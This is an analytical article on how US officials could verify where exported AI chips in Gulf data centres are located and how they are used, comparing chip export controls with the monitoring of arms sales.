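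One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Abu Dhabi within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. The nearest part of China is more than 2,000 km from Abu Dhabi, so the chip cannot be in China.

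The server can repeat this check every hour, whereas an inspector counts sensitive missiles once a year. But the result only shows the chip's maximum distance from the server. A circle of 1,500 km around Abu Dhabi also includes most of Iran, so BIS would need faster replies or more servers to confirm that a chip is in a particular building. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. BIS would then know that the chip had stopped replying but not where it was, and would still have to send someone to look.

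### Counting 35,000 chips and finding out who uses them

Suppose a data centre near Abu Dhabi holds 35,000 GB300s, and a BIS officer arrives with the serial numbers.

Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, each rack weighing more than a tonne, so the officer should find about 486 racks. The officer does not need to read every serial number, because if 1 percent of the chips (350) were missing, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. The officer can also use the data centre's computers to check each chip's secret key, which would expose an empty casing.

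Counting the chips would be more conclusive than inspecting air-to-air missiles under Golden Sentry. A buyer may have fired a missing missile in training or sent it abroad with a squadron, so the officer may have to rely on the buyer's explanation. The officer would rarely have to do that for a missing chip.

Now suppose that a software company in Singapore rents 2,000 of these chips for six weeks. The racks stay where they are, and a count on any day would still find all 35,000 chips. To learn whether the rental broke the rules, the officer would have to establish other facts:

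1. **The customer's identity.** The contract and payments show the name of the Singaporean company. Its real owner could be a Chinese company that hides behind several others, and no record in the data centre would reveal that.
2. **The users.** Login records contain network addresses, but a user in Shenzhen can connect through a server in Singapore.
3. **The work.** Usage logs can show that one job ran on all 2,000 chips for weeks, which suggests that the customer was training a large model. They are much less likely to show whether the customer wants the model for designing drugs or for picking military targets.
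4. **The result.** A trained model is a file. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, and an ordinary business connection of one gigabit per second can send that abroad in a little over two hours.

An inventory of chips, like an inventory of bombs, does not show how they are used. The evidence of use is better for chips, however, because a data centre records every job as part of its normal business, if only for billing, while American officials never had access to Saudi target files. According to the UAE Embassy, G42's system will track every workload cryptographically and ensure that only authorised organisations use the chips.

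The value of those records depends on who keeps them. If G42 collects the logs and passes on a summary, American officials are relying on the buyer's own report, as they do when a buyer counts its own weapons in a war zone. If the chips or an independent company produce signed logs that G42 cannot alter, the evidence is much stronger. Even then, somebody has to look beyond the data centre to investigate the Singaporean company's owners.

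### Purpose, transfer and security

The three promises that weapons buyers make are useful for comparing the two systems, although the chip buyers' actual promises are secret.

| | Weapons | AI chips in the Gulf | Does the record on weapons carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Congress set broad permitted uses; inspectors do not track use | Some uses and users need a licence; no public list of what G42 or Humain agreed to; logs could show some of the use | Partly. The limits are vague in both cases, but much better evidence could exist for chips |
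| **Transfer** | The buyer needs written consent; Emirati vehicles reached militias without it | BIS controls who receives the chips; a customer can use them remotely without moving them | Not for moving the racks, which is hard to hide; yes for access through middlemen |
| **Security** | Published standards, with yearly counts for the most sensitive weapons | Unpublished requirements; G42 describes access controls and staff screening | Only partly. A data centre is easy to inspect, but an intruder can break in over the internet |

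Transfer to third parties is where chips differ most from weapons. The UAE had to drive an armoured vehicle to a militia to share it, and journalists could later photograph it. G42 could let a foreign army use 2,000 chips by opening an account, which would leave nothing to photograph. But a physical handover of chips is much more likely to be noticed than the handover of vehicles in Yemen was, because officials know which building to check.

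The July rule lets the Emirati armed forces receive advanced chips without a licence. Its list sets no separate limit on what they may do with the chips, though an army can use the same processors to translate documents or to choose targets. When those forces buy American bombs, by contrast, they promise to use them only for purposes that Congress has allowed.

### Why sceptics expect weak enforcement

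Sceptics see the same problems that weakened the terms on weapons: the buyer is a valued ally, the promises are vague and there are few inspectors. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told Congress in February that to the best of his knowledge G42 had cut its ties with China. But critics of the July rule fear that G42 will rent its computing power to Beijing, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026).

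BIS's record on Chinese companies abroad supports some of this suspicion. In May 2025 the Commerce Department stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule that required licences for selling advanced chips to these companies. It did not clarify for a year whether exporters still needed the licences, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls on China. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that they did. American prosecutors have also charged three people over a scheme that allegedly sent $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. In November, Arab News carried a Reuters report, *US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal, source says* (2026), that Washington was about to blacklist a data-centre company in Singapore.

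These cases show that middlemen can evade the export rules on a large scale. They are weaker evidence about G42 and Humain, which are well-known companies that the United States watches much more closely. If a Gulf data centre did help a Chinese company, it would more likely rent chips to a front company than smuggle them out.

The strongest inference from the weapons record is that the US may lack the political will to enforce its terms on chips. In at least 50 years, no Gulf state has lost the right to buy American weapons because of a violation, and presidents have usually found reasons to keep selling. The incentives are similar for chips. BIS promised to favour applications from MGX, the company behind the deal with the Trump family's cryptocurrency business that Senator Murphy criticised in 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the Commerce Secretary testify about the rule, according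 to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Minority staff on the Senate Banking Committee counted at least ten policy decisions that benefited the UAE after Emirati investments in the Trump family's business.

Helberg denied that the investments had secured the chips, saying the US wants to export them anyway. Even if he is right, a government that wants to export as many chips as it can has little reason to look hard for violations.

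### Testing the defenders' case

Defenders of the chip sales reply that data centres are easier to control than armies because they have fixed sites, American operators and usage logs, and because the buyers need more chips.

Gulf data centres are easier to inspect than the weapons that went astray in Yemen because they stay in one place. BIS also has an officer in the UAE. However, visits may not be possible in a war, and Iran has threatened OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi, according to TNW.

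American operators reduce the risk for some chips, but not for those that G42 owns and rents out itself. G42 is building the first large cluster, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI, in partnership with Oracle and others. Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, obtained the right to audit how G42 uses its technology. Regulators can fine American operators and courts can jail their executives, neither of which was possible with the Saudi air force. BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million in February 2026 for exporting chipmaking equipment to a blacklisted company. The case shows that BIS punishes American companies, but also that they sometimes break the rules.

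Usage logs could be the biggest improvement over the way weapons are monitored. Helberg called G42's planned monitoring "unprecedented", and Golden Sentry has nothing comparable. So far, though, it is only a promised pilot. Nobody has published a test of the system, described what American officials can see, or explained what they would do if it flagged a suspicious customer. Outsiders supplied much of the evidence on strikes in Yemen, but they cannot see how chips are used inside a data centre, so it might take a leak for the public to learn that officials had ignored an alarm.

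The argument that a buyer's dependence on further supply gives the seller leverage has the best support in the history of weapons sales. Buyers have conceded the most while they were still waiting for something from the seller. The UAE, for example, stopped work at a port during the F-35 talks. Similarly, G42 removed Huawei equipment from its operations before Microsoft invested. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so a buyer needs new ones far more often than an air force needs new jets.

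BIS has already given up part of that leverage. Before July it could block G42's next shipment by withholding a licence. Now it would have to remove G42 from a public list or wait for the exemption to expire in April 2027. The stated test at that deadline is whether G42 has become an American company, which it could pass with the right shareholders whether or not it had met the security requirements. If G42 complied but failed the test, BIS could still take its conduct into account when G42 applied to stay on the list.
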